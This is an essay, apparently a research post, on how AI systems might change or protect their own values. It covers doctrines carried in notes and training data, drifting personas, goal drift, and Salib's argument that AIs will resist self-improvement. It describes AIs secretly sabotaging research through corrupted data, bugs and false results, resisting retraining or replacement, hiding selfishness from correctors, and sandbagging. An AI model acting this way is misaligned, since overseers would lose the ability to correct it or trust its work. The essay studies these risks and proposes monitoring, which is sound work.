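People hold an ideology in their brains, but a language model can hold one outside its weights. The weights usually stay the same while the model is in use, and the model works from its context, the text that includes its instructions and what it has written so far. An ideology in that text can influence everything the model does until the text is gone.

An AI that works for weeks often also has a stored memory, such as a folder of notes that it reads at the start of each session. If it writes "our real purpose is to preserve all knowledge" in the notes, it will read that sentence again every session. It could also send the sentence to other agents, which could save it in their own notes. If developers later train a model on text that contains the doctrine, some of it may end up in the new model's weights.

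Developers already give models written principles to follow, so taking values from a document would be normal for a model. To change its values this way, the AI would only have to find a different document or write one.

| | A doctrine in text the AI reads | A doctrine in training text | Direct editing of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Permission to read, and to save notes or send messages if the doctrine is to last | A way to get text into the training data | The weights, and hardware to run the changed version |
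| Speed | Seconds | Usually months, until developers train a new model | Possibly minutes, once the AI knows what to change |
| How to reverse it | Delete the text and every copy | Retrain, or return to an older model | Restore a saved copy |
| Accuracy | Covers only what the AI can put into words, and each reader has to interpret it | Hard to predict what the model will learn | Potentially very high, if the AI understands its weights |
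| What people can see | The words, if they find them | The words, among a vast amount of other text | That the weights changed, but not what the change means |

The main advantage of adopting a doctrine is that almost any AI could do it. It requires no special access and no understanding of the AI's own weights, so an AI could do it long before becoming superintelligent. It also avoids the side effects of retraining. An AI that wanted to keep its values through a change of weights might sensibly write them down first so that the next version could read them.

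The AI's notes about its values will be cruder than the values themselves. A note might say that a certain person is a good friend, and a successor that trusted the note might treat that person well. But the successor would lack the small habits that made up the friendship. Even if the AI added ten thousand more notes, it could only describe the habits it had noticed.

Anyone with a saved copy of a model can tell that its weights have changed, but may have no idea what the change does. People can read a written doctrine, but may not notice that it matters. A note such as "always consider the long-term interests of all minds" could be a harmless reminder, or the reason the AI has stopped following instructions.

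Adopting an ideology can also lead to a change in weights. If an AI adopts a doctrine from its context and then helps prepare its successor's training data, it may choose examples that fit the doctrine, and the successor would then have the doctrine in its weights. *Value systematization* considers a similar case, in which a model reasons about how to trade off its goals in an unfamiliar situation and training then builds its conclusions into the weights. The doctrine might not even have to appear in the data to be passed on, because models can transmit tendencies through text that seems unrelated to those tendencies.

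### Changed values or a convincing performance?

Language models learn by predicting text by all sorts of people, so they can talk like believers in almost anything, just as an actor can learn a monk's prayers without becoming religious. When a model starts to preach an ideology, it may have changed its values, or it may be continuing the conversation in the style that seems to fit.

We can't settle this from what the model says, because both explanations predict the same words. A better test would be to give the model a task where the doctrine and the model's usual values require different actions, and where acting on the doctrine puts the model at a disadvantage. We could also remove the text that introduced the doctrine and see whether the model returns to normal. If it does, the doctrine was only in the context. But an agent that always works from notes containing that text, and consistently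 acts on the doctrine, still believes it for most practical purposes.

The best-known case of a model drifting towards a set of ideas without being asked to is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), the report published with those models. Researchers connected two copies of a model and let them talk, with little or no instruction on what to discuss. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 of the 30-turn conversations between copies of Opus 4, about 96 times per conversation on average. The copies typically moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to spiritual themes, often ending in emojis or near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor (an attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards from many starting points) and said it had emerged without intentional training.

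Opus 4 also reached this state in some automated safety tests where it had a specific task or role, including some harmful tasks. It did so within 50 turns in about 13% of the conversations.

A slight leaning could be enough to produce the pattern. If each reply made a theme 10% stronger, the theme would be about 17 times as strong after 30 replies. Two copies of the same model share the same leaning, so neither changes the subject, as a human with other interests usually would.

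This is good evidence that models can lead each other far from where they started without any change to their weights, but weak evidence of conversion to an ideology. The copies had nothing to decide in the open-ended conversations, so we can't tell whether the spiritual themes would have overridden anything. The 13% figure is more informative because the themes displaced a task, but a model that loses track of its task hasn't necessarily adopted a doctrine about what matters.

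### Personas that spread

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez collected public posts by people whose chatbots, mostly ChatGPT running GPT-4o, had taken on new personas from around April 2025. The personas commonly talked about spirals, recursion and the awakening of AI, and many had names and called for recognition as conscious beings. Users set up websites and forums for them and posted messages on their behalf.

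Some of the posts could help a persona spread. They included prompts that people could paste into their own chatbots to bring out a similar character, and texts meant to restore a persona if its conversation was lost. Others seemed intended to get into the training data of future models. In the same month, OpenAI had expanded ChatGPT's memory to draw on a user's earlier conversations, which may also have helped personas persist between chats.

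So these personas used nearly every route in the table except direct editing of weights, and they didn't need to plan any of it. A chain letter spreads without any intent of its own, because some versions get people to copy them. Similarly, if a thousand users each bring out a slightly different persona, other people will see the ones that prompt users to share them.

The personas relied heavily on people, who chose which conversations to continue, saved the texts and pasted them elsewhere, and may have steered the chatbot towards what they hoped to hear. A collection of public posts also can't show how common the personas were, or whether one that spoke of liberating AI would have acted on it if it had been running an email account or a laboratory. The case shows that a doctrine can outlast the conversation that produced it, but not whether it can take control of a capable agent.

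### Agents that drift from their goals

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues instructed models to pursue a goal while trading shares in a simulated market, then put them in situations that pushed them towards a competing goal. Every model drifted to some extent. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some extra support, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words) in the hardest setting. As the record of a task grew longer, the models became more likely to repeat patterns in it, and this tendency correlated with the drift.

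*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the test with newer models and found that most of them kept to their goals even under deliberate pressure. The researchers then had some of them start from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Many continued to drift, and of those tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

An agent that reads its predecessor's notes is in much the same position as those models. It may be able to resist a bad idea that someone proposes directly, yet continue a bad practice because the notes make it look normal. An AI that relies on its memory to preserve its values would have to worry about this, since the memory could also preserve its mistakes.

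These agents may not have adopted an ideology in the full sense, since nobody found that they had accepted a doctrine and used it to judge their other drives. Their drift is closer to the last stage of Nina's conversion, in which past choices make similar choices easier, but it did not begin with a belief, as hers did. They had also received their goals only recently, so they were losing an instruction rather than a value that training had built into them.

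It isn't clear that more capable AIs will find doctrines more tempting. *Value systematization* argues that most people reject utilitarianism because they care more about keeping their existing values than about having simple ones, and that early AGIs will probably be even more conservative. A large neural network has more space and data than a human brain, so an AI has less need to compress its values. But training might reward an AI for explaining its intentions before it acts, which would favor intentions it can explain in a sentence, and doctrines are very good at supplying those.

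### Would a superintelligence see through it?

Ruthenis's point about frozen weights is a reply to much of this. An AI that keeps its original drives can undo a bad compilation, and it could undo a mistaken doctrine the same way, because the doctrine would be only an idea in its working memory. Ruthenis also assumes the AI is superintelligent by the time it settles on its final values, so "it's not going to be fooled by whatever it reads in the data".

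The part about frozen weights is persuasive but limited. Nina can't recover the person she was before she read the book, but an AI could start a fresh copy of itself that had never come across the doctrine. It could ask what the copy thought, or compare the copy's choices with its own.

Frozen drives also have a weakness. In Ruthenis's model, they can't learn to recognise and resist new threats to themselves, as drives that keep learning can. Suppose an AI has a frozen drive against killing that responds to descriptions of killing. If a doctrine described killing as "merging a mind into the archive", the drive might not respond. A person's aversion to killing could extend to the new phrase once they saw what it meant in practice.

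The argument also depends heavily on its assumption about timing. The AI may come across the doctrine while it is still fairly easy to fool, and the doctrine can then influence whether it keeps inquiring. If the doctrine includes the belief that further doubt is a waste of time, the AI may settle on its final values well before it becomes a superintelligence. Once the AI has put the doctrine into its successor's training data, the doctrine will no longer be only an idea in working memory.

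The deeper difficulty is that the doctrine can affect what the AI counts as a mistake. Suppose the AI imagines 1,000 situations and finds that its drives conflict with the doctrine's verdict in 300 of them. If it treats its drives as evidence of what it values, the doctrine has failed in 30% of cases and needs at least some revision. But if the doctrine includes the claim that such conflicts are leftovers from training, which a clear-thinking mind should ignore, the AI won't count any of them as failures. It could reach this conclusion by reasoning flawlessly from the same evidence, and more intelligence would only help it explain the conflicts in greater detail.

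People do this on a smaller scale. Someone who thinks peace in a family means never arguing will see each avoided argument as a success. If a friend tells them the silence is making everyone miserable, they may hear a proposal to have less peace, because they are judging the criticism by the standard the friend is criticising.

The doctrine hasn't yet affected a fresh copy's judgement, but the AI still has to decide whether to listen to the copy. A converted AI might regard the copy as ignorant, much as Nina might regard a letter from herself at seventeen. The AI could also present the arguments for the doctrine to many copies, varying the order of the arguments, which is the test that *AGI and Lock-in* suggests for difficult rulings. But if every copy converted whatever the order, that could be because the AI would accept the doctrine on careful reflection, or because the doctrine exploits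 a weakness that all the copies share.

A commenter under Salamon's post expects this kind of problem to be permanent. Every mind must start with some assumptions it can't get from experience, such as how far to trust its memory and what sort of correction to accept. The commenter thinks there will be many stable sets of these assumptions, which among people take the form of religions and worldviews, and that the only way to judge between them is to see which ones last. But lasting is a poor test of whether a doctrine describes an AI's values, since the spiral personas that lasted longest were presumably the ones people found easiest to copy.

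The AI would be safer if it had set up the check before it encountered the doctrine. For instance, it could have arranged for a fresh copy of itself to review its notes every week and delete any principle the copy didn't accept. This would make it much harder for one bad argument to take over, but also harder for the AI to learn anything about its values that took more than a week to understand. The AI would have to decide in advance which risk it minded more.

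Superintelligence might also undermine a doctrine without anybody checking it. In *Ah Motiva 2*, tsvibt imagines a parliament that can't understand a powerful new technology. The parliament may be able to handle anything its members put before it, but power passes to whoever can use the technology. In a mind, the new technology could be a new way of thinking. If the doctrine gives no guidance on how to use it, the AI's other drives may take control of that use first. To keep guiding the AI, a doctrine would need to cover how to deal with ideas that nobody had thought of when it was written. An AI that followed such a doctrine could reach conclusions very far from the ones that converted it.

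## What would follow for people if self-alignment were easy, or hard?

An AI that expects to lose its values if it becomes smarter has a reason not to improve itself. Many accounts of how AI could destroy humanity assume that a capable AI would improve itself, use its new abilities to improve itself again, and soon be beyond anyone's control. If self-alignment is hard, the AI might choose not to start this process, and people would have more time.

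### Why an AI might fear its successor

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, has developed this idea in the most detail, in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He starts from the usual reasons for people to fear an AI much cleverer than they are: its goals could be almost anything, it would probably want resources and protection whatever its goals were, and nobody knows how to align it. He argues that an AI considering whether to build a cleverer AI has the same reasons to be afraid.

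Suppose a paperclip-making AI wants to build a better version of itself. It could train the new AI with a copy of its own reward function. But if that function counts only the clips each AI makes itself, the new AI would compete with it for steel, and would be better at it.

The two AIs could avoid competing by sharing one reward for all their clips, but the old AI may not care about the reward. It may have learned in training to value bending metal, because bending metal into clips earned the reward. Its successor might discover that casting clips earns more, and learn to value casting instead. The factory's owner would consider this an improvement, but the old AI would see a powerful machine wasting metal that could have been bent.

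In goal misgeneralisation, an AI learns to pursue something that only accompanied the reward in training. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI earned a reward for opening chests and used up a key on each one. The training levels always had more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped it earn more reward. When researchers put the AI in levels with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. An AI can copy its reward function, which is readable code, but its preference for keys is harder to copy because it is spread across its weights.

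Exact copies of the AI would have the same tastes, but if it wants to be the one bending the metal, each copy is a rival. Salib expects this kind of self-centred goal to be common, because training usually has to reward an AI for what it does and not for what happens elsewhere. That inference seems hasty, because children who are praised for their own drawings can still grow up to enjoy other people's.

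Faster hardware looks like the safest improvement, but the AI might need to build a chip factory to get it, which people could notice. Salib also doubts that speed would leave its values unchanged. A human mind running thousands of times faster would find the outside world painfully slow, and might soon care about different things.

The AI can't count on undoing a bad change afterwards, either. In a shorter version of the argument, Salib points out that a successor with different goals would want to keep those goals.

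### Which ability comes first

Whether an AI would hold back depends on when it acquires three abilities: noticing the risk, improving itself, and aligning the improved version. Salib considers all six orders in which they could arrive:

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, improve, align | Waits until it can align its successor | Low |
| Notice, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
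| Improve, notice, align | Improves for a while, then stops to work on alignment | Moderate |
| Improve, align, notice | Improves without ever stopping | High |
| Align, notice, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, notice | Improves as soon as it can | High |

He thinks the order in the top row is by far the most likely, because easier problems usually get solved first. To improve itself on purpose, an AI has to know that it has goals and that a better version might pursue them in unexpected ways, which is nearly all it needs to know to see the danger. Aligning a successor is harder than making it capable, because only a small fraction of capable designs are also aligned. People show the same pattern, since most can follow the plot of *Terminator 2*, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment.

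Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off when AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have any say". People and AIs would then have similar abilities and face similarly hard problems, and people might solve theirs first.

Part of his evidence was that GPT-4 could explain the risk but wasn't very good at machine-learning research. AI agents have since become much better at such research, as the automated alignment study showed. So AIs seem to be gaining the ability to notice the risk before the ability to improve AI, as he expected. But people decide whether to build the next model, and an AI's reluctance matters little if nobody asks it.

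Salib also argues that the dangerous rows are less worrying than they seem. An AI would learn alignment before it learned to improve itself only if alignment were the easier problem. People can already make AI more capable, so they would then presumably solve alignment soon too.

This is the weakest step, because it assumes that alignment is about equally hard for people and for AIs. An AI may need only a successor that resembles itself, which it can compare with copies of itself and judge by its own standards. It could solve that problem before people solved theirs. The dangerous rows would then be likely, without the good news Salib expects to come with them.

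### How much the AI would have to lose

An AI that is doing well by its own values has less reason to risk changing itself. Suppose improving itself is worth 100 if its values survive and nothing if they don't. An AI that expects 10 from staying as it is would need more than a 10% chance that its values survive to justify the change, while one that expects 80 would need more than an 80% chance.

Rivals make waiting less attractive. If the AI that expects 80 has a chance r of losing everything to a rival while it waits, waiting is worth only 80 × (1 − r):

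| Chance of losing everything while waiting | What waiting is worth | Improve if the chance of survival is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 80% |
| 25% | 60 | 60% |
| 50% | 40 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 8% |

The rival might be another AI that cares less about keeping its values, or the next model from the same company, because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. An AI that refuses to improve so as to protect its values could still lose everything when somebody switches it off. A company that replaces its models every few months may therefore be giving them a reason to improve themselves even at the risk of changing their values.

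Waiting can also give the AI time to learn. Suppose its values have a 30% chance of surviving if it improves itself now, but a year of research would raise that to 90%. If it has a 20% chance of being replaced during the year, waiting gives its values a 72% chance of surviving (0.8 × 90%), compared with 30% if it improves now. Even an AI that is miserable now should wait in that case. If its chance of being replaced were above two thirds, it should improve at once.

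Salib thinks AIs may find it easier than people to agree on a pause, because there might be only a few AIs able to improve themselves, they could show each other their code, and exact copies could predict what the others would do. He also thinks the situation may resemble a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating as long as they trust the others to do the same. Cooperation is easier to reach in a stag hunt than in a game where each player gains by cheating whatever the others do.

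The AIs might also have to stop people from building the successor. Salib suggests that they could secretly corrupt a research team's data, put bugs in its code, or give it false results. He presents this as a way AIs might save humanity from superintelligence. But an AI that sabotages research because it fears being replaced would have the same reason to sabotage research on aligning AI with people, since a model that people could trust would also replace it.

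### Could people and the AI help each other?

An AI that can't yet align its successor might want help, and the people best able to help are working on much the same problem. *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* describes a hypothetical AI of roughly human ability that wants to preserve its goals and has run out of simple ways to improve itself. The AI offers alignment researchers a deal in which they work on the problem together, and afterwards the AI gets some of the future it wants and people get some of the future they want.

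Honesty could suit both sides, because lying takes effort that the AI could spend on the research. If the research succeeded, people might understand the AI well enough to check whether it meant to keep its word. They could also build another AI that was aligned with them, and the first AI might trust that one more than its human partners to honour the deal.

The post calls this a "really really bad plan", mainly because several unlikely things have to be true at once:

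- The AI is about as able as people at the research and at negotiating, and no better than people at the skills it would need to seize power.
- It is too worried about its goals to modify itself without a solution.
- It thinks that working with people is the best way to find one.
- People can really help before somebody builds a less cautious AI.
- The AI doesn't break the deal, or twist its terms until people get nothing.

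If each of these had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all five would be about 3%. At 80% each it would be about 33%. They probably aren't independent, since a less capable AI is both more likely to need help and less able to cheat.

The AI could also pretend to need help in order to win people's trust. Worse, if its own alignment problem is the easier one, the partners would probably solve it before they finished the human half. The AI would then lose its reason to avoid improving itself, which might have been the main thing keeping it weak. People would do better to insist on solving their half first, but an AI that expected to be replaced soon might not agree to wait.

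The commenter who expected such an AI to choose slower kinds of improvement also thought it would have less interest in turning on people early and more in doing so later, once it had become an essential part of society. Slower improvement would give people more time to study the AI, but they would also come to depend on it during that time.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein later proposed a legal kind of bargain, in which AIs would be able to make contracts, own property and bring legal claims against people who interfere with them. Salib explains in a 2025 AXRP podcast interview, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, that they have in mind AIs whose own goals overlap only partly with what people want.

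Rights like these would give an AI something to lose. Suppose it values improving itself at 100 if it keeps its values and 0 if it loses them. If rights raised the value of not improving from 10 to 60, it would need a 60% chance of keeping its values to take the risk, up from 10%. But an AI with money could also pay for research on its own alignment, which would lead it to improve itself sooner.

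### If self-alignment is easy

An AI that could reliably align its successors would have no such reason to hold back. The values it had when it gained this ability could shape every later version, possibly for as long as civilisation lasts. People would have to get those values right before that point, because afterwards the AI could stop people from changing them.

Ordinary training may not do this in time. Ruthenis expects training to stop correcting an AI's goals once they are nearly right. If an AI pursuing its own goals already does what training rewards in 95% of cases, making it more capable will usually raise its score faster than fixing the other 5%. The AI may then become clever enough to realise that training could change its goals, and start behaving well to protect them.

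Some people hope that an AI that is 95% aligned would fix the remaining 5% itself. Ruthenis thinks an AI left to reason about its values is likely to become less aligned.

### Taking out the drives

*Value Formation* proposes modifying the AI before it can work out its values from its drives. Developers would train it until it had a general planner, then find the drives in its network and delete them all. Next, they would search the AI's picture of the world for the concept of corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. They would deliberately create a wrapper-mind by making corrigibility the planner's only goal, then let the AI improve itself as far as it could.

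This is drastic, but Ruthenis doesn't trust the gentler alternative of giving the AI one strong drive to care about people and hoping that it survives the merging of values. Like the vain man who swapped his cars for yachts, the AI might decide that it had only liked people as an example of something more general, which could be all thinking beings or something that paperclips provide with fewer resources.

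Small gaps in the drive could also matter. Ruthenis gives a deliberately unrealistic example of an AI whose concern for people doesn't cover the loss of a thumb, and which also has a weaker drive toward cruelty. A planner trying to satisfy both drives would find that it could tear off thumbs without going against the stronger one. The shard-theory commenter was not convinced that the caring drive had to be perfect. A drive to care about people would presumably weigh against any plan to look for its blind spots.

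The operation itself has serious problems. Nobody can yet separate a network's drives from its knowledge. The drives also contain skills, so deleting the camper's alarm at crunching noises would delete some of what the camper knows about forests. Ruthenis accepts this loss and expects the planner to relearn what it needs. But if the planner is made of drives, as the commenter thinks, deleting the drives would delete the planner too. Even on Ruthenis's view, the planner may need some extra structure to set itself sensible tasks, and Ruthenis hasn't worked out how hard it would be to keep that structure.

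Developers would also have very little time to intervene. They would have to do so just after the planner appeared, because an AI that had finished working out its values would be superintelligent and could get around anything they tried. If the AI's concept of corrigibility were slightly wrong, it would have no other drives left to make it hesitate, whereas a person who adopts a bad principle usually still has some qualms.

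### An AI that corrects its own flaws

Some writers think alignment has a "basin of attraction", like a bowl in which a marble rolls to the bottom wherever it is placed. On this view, developers only have to get an AI's values close enough, and the AI will correct the remaining errors itself.

Paul Christiano, quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, first argued that an AI with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences will tend to build successors with the same distortion. A corrigible AI would prefer to build successors that share the overseer's actual preferences, even if its own don't yet match them perfectly. Self-alignment would therefore preserve the first AI's mistakes, while the corrigible AI would try to fix its own.

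*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* extends the claim to any sufficiently capable AI whose values are close enough to human ones. It sets out the reasoning that the AI would have to follow, which goes roughly like this:

1. People made me, so my purpose is whatever they were trying to make.
2. They were new to building AIs like me and probably made mistakes, including in what I value.
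3. I can't ask my present values whether to replace them, because they will always vote for themselves. The proposed new values would vote for themselves too.
4. So I have to find out which set is closer to what my makers would want if they knew more and thought better. That will take a lot of research on people, and their cooperation.
5. A mistake could kill them, so I should go carefully and let them shut me down.

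The reasoning works only if the AI is willing to change its values, cares what people want, and makes more progress than mistakes. An AI whose fixed goal is to do what people would want may meet the first condition, because it could understand people better without changing that goal.

The last condition is easy to underestimate. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an AI would choose wrongly in 100 situations out of 1,000. It can recognise 80 of these mistakes, and sees nothing wrong with the other 20. Each round of repairs removes half of the mistakes it recognises and adds some new ones, which it can also recognise. After many rounds, the total settles down:

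| New mistakes in each round | Mistakes in the end |
|---|---|
| 2 | 24 |
| 20 | 60 |
| 40 | 100 |
| 60 | 140 |

The AI gets better if each round adds fewer than 40 mistakes, and worse if it adds more. It never gets below 20 mistakes unless people can show it what it has missed and it believes them.

The first step in the reasoning has a different problem, which is that an AI could agree that people made it for a purpose and still not care. According to the same post, evolution gives living things the purpose of passing on their genes. People have known about evolution since Darwin and mostly haven't adopted that purpose. Salib asks how many people would give up the goal of not starving in return for descendants who were 20% more fertile. The reasoning might persuade an AI that already wanted to be what its makers intended, but it gives other AIs no reason to start wanting that.

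Its own author concedes that an AI trained on a lot of human writing would very likely want to be treated as though it were alive, and would almost certainly start outside the basin. Today's language models learn from human writing, so developers would first have to train much of that attitude out. A partly selfish AI might also understand the reasoning perfectly and still hide its selfishness from the people who wanted to correct it.

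*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects to the basin picture itself. It describes the basin as an abstract way of talking about how engineers improve a design by testing it, finding out what is wrong, and fixing it. Corrigibility matters because an AI without it has reason to interfere with that process. But the picture wrongly suggests that the AI would become aligned even if nobody understood how, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Keeping an AI correctable gives engineers the chance to fix it, but they still have to know how.

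### Living with a fixed goal

If either plan went slightly wrong, people could be sharing a world with an AI whose goal was nearly right and impossible to change. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, nostalgebraist argues that this would be a nightmare, because a powerful mind with one goal pushes everything towards whatever extreme suits that goal best. Such a mind can sacrifice anything the goal leaves out for the smallest gain in something it includes.

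For example, suppose people need ten things, and an AI has 100 units of effort to divide among them. With the right goal, it might put 10 units into each. With a goal that leaves one out, it would put about 11 into each of the other nine and none into the tenth. People would hardly notice if the tenth was a particular kind of sweet. But if it was the freedom to refuse the AI's help, they might have plenty to eat and still live under the AI's control for the rest of history.

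A wrapper-mind's goal also can't mature. nostalgebraist contrasts a wrapper-mind with a child who loves spaceships at eight and might come to love engineering at eighteen and physics at thirty, without having understood either at eight. A wrapper-mind would gain the thirty-year-old's abilities and far more, but use them all for the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. Even if it saw that the idea was confused, it wouldn't want a better one.

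nostalgebraist therefore thinks almost every other mind would have reason to unite against a wrapper-mind, including other wrapper-minds with slightly different goals. A superintelligence that could change its mind would still be bad for people because they would no longer be in charge, but they could at least argue with it.

Vladimir Nesov replies that a wrapper-mind with the right goal would serve people best, which is hard to dismiss if the goal is in fact right. If the goal is to find out what people would want after careful thought, and to keep checking, the AI should discover the tenth thing for itself. It would also resist bribes and threats from anyone who wanted it to serve them instead, which an AI open to persuasion might not.

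Turner doubts that wrapper-minds are the best way to achieve goals. Even if they are, this reply depends on getting the instruction right the first time. Someone has to specify whose wishes count and what "careful thought" means. If people in 1700 had fixed such an instruction, it might have left out most of humanity. An AI that could still be corrected would be less efficient, but that seems worth accepting when nobody knows how to check the goal.

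### Signs to look for now

AI systems already help make their successors. In the alignment study by Chen and colleagues, one model wrote training data for a slightly more capable one. Nothing in the study suggests the reluctance Salib predicts. The agents sometimes cheated, but mostly to get better scores, whereas an AI that feared its successor would be more likely to do bad work on purpose.

This is weak evidence against Salib, because the study wasn't designed to look for reluctance. His argument also concerns AIs that pursue their own goals over time, and today's models may not have goals stable enough to be worth protecting. The closest evidence of reluctance so far comes from the models that acted to protect their values from further training. But they were resisting a change to themselves, and might not object to a separate model having different values.

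Researchers could test for reluctance more directly. They could ask a model to do the same job several hundred times, sometimes telling it that the work will improve an unrelated model and sometimes that it will improve its own replacement. They could also vary whether the replacement would share its values. If the model did worse work only when the replacement would have different values, that would look a lot like what Salib describes. If it did worse work on any replacement, it might object to being replaced at all. Either way, researchers would have to check that the model wasn't acting out stories about AI from its training data.

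If an AI could change its values by adopting an ideology, checking its weights would not be enough. People would also have to monitor its notes, its messages to other agents and any training data it prepares for a successor. A routine-looking note such as "treat objections to this principle as leftovers from training" might be the most worrying kind, because an AI that followed it would dismiss its own objections to the principle.

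Developers could regularly give the same tasks to the working AI and to a fresh copy without its notes. Most differences would be harmless, since notes are supposed to help. Developers would want to investigate cases where the AI with notes stops protecting something it once did, such as a user's privacy, and cites a principle nobody gave it.

Some of what an AI writes could protect values that people want it to keep. Another commenter on *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* suggests that language models that imitate people might keep roughly human values by working at it, even if they naturally tend towards other values. Their current behaviour influences how developers train later models, so a model that consistently acts on those values helps to pass them on. A developer who deleted every statement of principle from an AI's notes might remove a dangerous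 doctrine, or might remove the principles that kept the AI behaving decently.
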